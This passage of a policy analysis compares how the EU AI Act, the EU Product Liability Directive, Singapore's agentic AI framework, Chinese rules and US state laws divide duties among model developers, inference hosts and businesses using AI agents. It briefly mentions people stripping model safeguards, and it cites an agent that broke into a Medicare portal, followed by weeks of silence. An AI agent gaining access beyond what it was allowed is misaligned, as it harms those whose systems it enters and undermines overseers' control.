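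A developer could ease the conflict by publishing standard terms and test results alongside the weights. The AI Office may also write voluntary model terms, though under the Act these are mainly for suppliers of tools, services and components. If the developer doesn't respond, the wholesaler can't fulfil its part of the duty, and its only safe choice is to use another model.

If a developer bars its model from the EU market altogether, a company that nevertheless builds the model into a system for that market would count as the model's provider under the Commission's 2025 guidelines. That company would then have to describe training it had no part in and publish a summary of data it had never seen.

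The inference host in arrangement 3 is in the opposite position, with plenty of information and few duties. On a plain reading of the Act, it is not the model's provider, because it didn't develop the model, and it is not the deployer, because the customer uses the system under its own authority. Nor is it a distributor, because distributors pass on AI systems and a bare model is not yet a system. A host that added its own branded chat window would become a provider, but one that sells only API access seems to have no general duty to screen prompts, keep logs or check customers. If a customer built a high-risk system on its service, the host's main duty would come through the written agreement.

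| Party | Duty under the Act | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of an ordinary open-weight model | Agree in writing to help companies that build high-risk systems on it | The developer doesn't know who they are |
| Developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk | Keep assessing and reducing the risks after release | It can't see most use or recall copies |
| Person who strips a model's safeguards | Probably none as a model provider | The change takes too little computing to count |
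| Inference host | Written agreement with customers that build high-risk systems | No general duty to screen or log, though it has every prompt |
| Model repository or compute provider | None aimed specifically at its role | It could help to trace copies or large-scale use |
| Wholesaler sorting job applications | Those of both provider and user, from December 2027 | It may lack the skill or the information |
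| Wholesaler paying invoices | Staff training, disclosure and marking | No duty to log or to check payments |

Some of these gaps are reasonable. If compute providers had to inspect their customers' machines, the loss of privacy would outweigh the harm prevented. The wholesaler can also reasonably be left to decide how to protect its own money. The gap for inference hosts is harder to justify, since they could run the same checks as a developer that hosts its own model.

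Another, wider problem is that some companies fall outside the Act's categories. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the makers of the tools agents use are often neither model nor system providers. The Act reaches them mainly through contracts with companies that build high-risk systems, and an agent that only pays invoices would involve no such contract.

### Who pays when a product fails

A different law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, decides some questions of compensation. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

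The directive would not help the wholesaler. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and only for death or injury, damaged property or destroyed data. It largely excludes property and data used for business. Money sent to a fraudster is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover. The wholesaler would have to rely on its contracts and on national law.

If a defective AI assistant deletes a private person's family photographs, its manufacturer may have to pay. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from something still under its control, such as an update it supplied or its failure to supply a safety update. The company behind a hosted assistant keeps that control as long as it runs the service.

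An open-weight developer keeps less control after release. It can publish a fix, but it isn't liable if the owner chooses not to install it. A developer that sells products around its open models would therefore have a good reason to keep publishing fixes. Someone who substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. This rule comes closer to covering people who strip safeguards from models than the Commission's test based on computing power does.

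But the directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A university's model would usually be exempt, as would a hobbyist's altered version. If a company builds such a model into an assistant and sells it, the company is responsible for the whole product. If the owner of the photographs built the assistant at home from free parts, there may be nobody to sue. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that gives a model away to attract customers to its other products, since supplying a free model can still be a commercial activity.

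The rules on evidence come close to putting the burden on whoever could have kept the records. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that never kept logs has nothing to withhold, so it can avoid this presumption. Judges can also presume a defect when a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove, which reduces the advantage of keeping no records but doesn't remove it.

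### Guidance in Singapore and rules in China

Singapore has chosen guidance over binding rules for agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is in version 1.5, which takes account of comments from more than 60 companies. The framework is for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them, so it would apply to the wholesaler in all four arrangements and to both of the agent's jobs.

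IMDA asks organisations to set out who is responsible for what, both internally and with outside vendors, because having many parties involved can leave nobody accountable. The new version of its framework separates companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build a system or app on it. This fits arrangement 2 better than a single "provider" category would, because a cloud company supplies the model and the wholesaler writes the agent. The framework also gives end users responsibilities, and expects the organisation to tell them what an agent can do and what data it can access.

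Its practical advice applies more directly to the forged invoice than anything in the AI Act does. It advises organisations to limit the tools and systems an agent can reach, require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and log what the agent does. In one of its examples, an agent needs human approval only for payments above a set amount, as the wholesaler's agent did. The framework warns that people come to trust a capable agent too readily, and suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule it and how quickly they respond. Very short response times could suggest that a clerk is approving payments without comparing account numbers.

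It also distinguishes controls written into the agent's prompt from structural controls and fixed rules, and its case study on OpenClaw extends it beyond agents that a company hosts. But a criminal has no reason to read it, and a wholesaler could ignore all of it without breaking any rule.

China has binding rules, which apply mainly to services. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. When a company finds people using its service illegally, it must warn them or limit or end their access, keep records and report the matter. The measures don't cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The operator of a public chatbot built on an open-weight model therefore has these duties, but a firm that uses the same model only internally does not.

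Under labelling rules in force since September 2025, services must add visible and hidden labels to AI-generated content. A service can leave off the visible label if a user asks, but it must then keep a log for at least six months. Someone running a model at home is not offering a service and could generate the content unlabelled.

China has relied more on recommendations for developers of open models. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wants these developers to work more closely with open-source communities on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who has which security obligations. This would give honest users better information, but it leaves open who would enforce the prohibitions after a model has been passed on several times.

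### State laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law that divides the duties for AI systems in general, so states have made their own. Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, is the clearest American example of a split between developer and deployer. It uses "deployer" much as the EU does. The law required developers of high-risk systems to tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations and training data. It also required deployers to manage the risks, assess the system's impact and let people challenge a decision. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

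Texas's law, in force since January 2026, names developers and deployers too, but it mostly forbids both from building or using AI with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging self-harm. It also protects a company from liability when somebody else uses its system in a forbidden way. This protection strongly favors open-weight developers, though people harmed by a model whose safeguards someone removed might object to it.

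Gardhouse and colleagues note that California and New York base their strictest duties on what kind of company the developer is, while the AI Act bases them on the purpose of a particular system. The states' approach avoids having to guess in advance what a general-purpose agent will be used for.

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline. If California's deadline had applied when OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, and the state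 had classed the break-in as a critical safety incident, the four weeks of silence afterwards would have been unlawful.

Under California law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, modify or copy. This includes publishing weights, so a large developer must report on an open model before release just as it would for a hosted one. After release, though, the developer can report only the incidents it hears about.

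Gardhouse and colleagues warn that laws aimed at large developers may not cover capable agents from smaller companies. These laws also don't cover companies that run models without training any. An inference host could serve the strongest open-weight models to thousands of businesses and have no duties under California's law, which places them on whoever trained the models.
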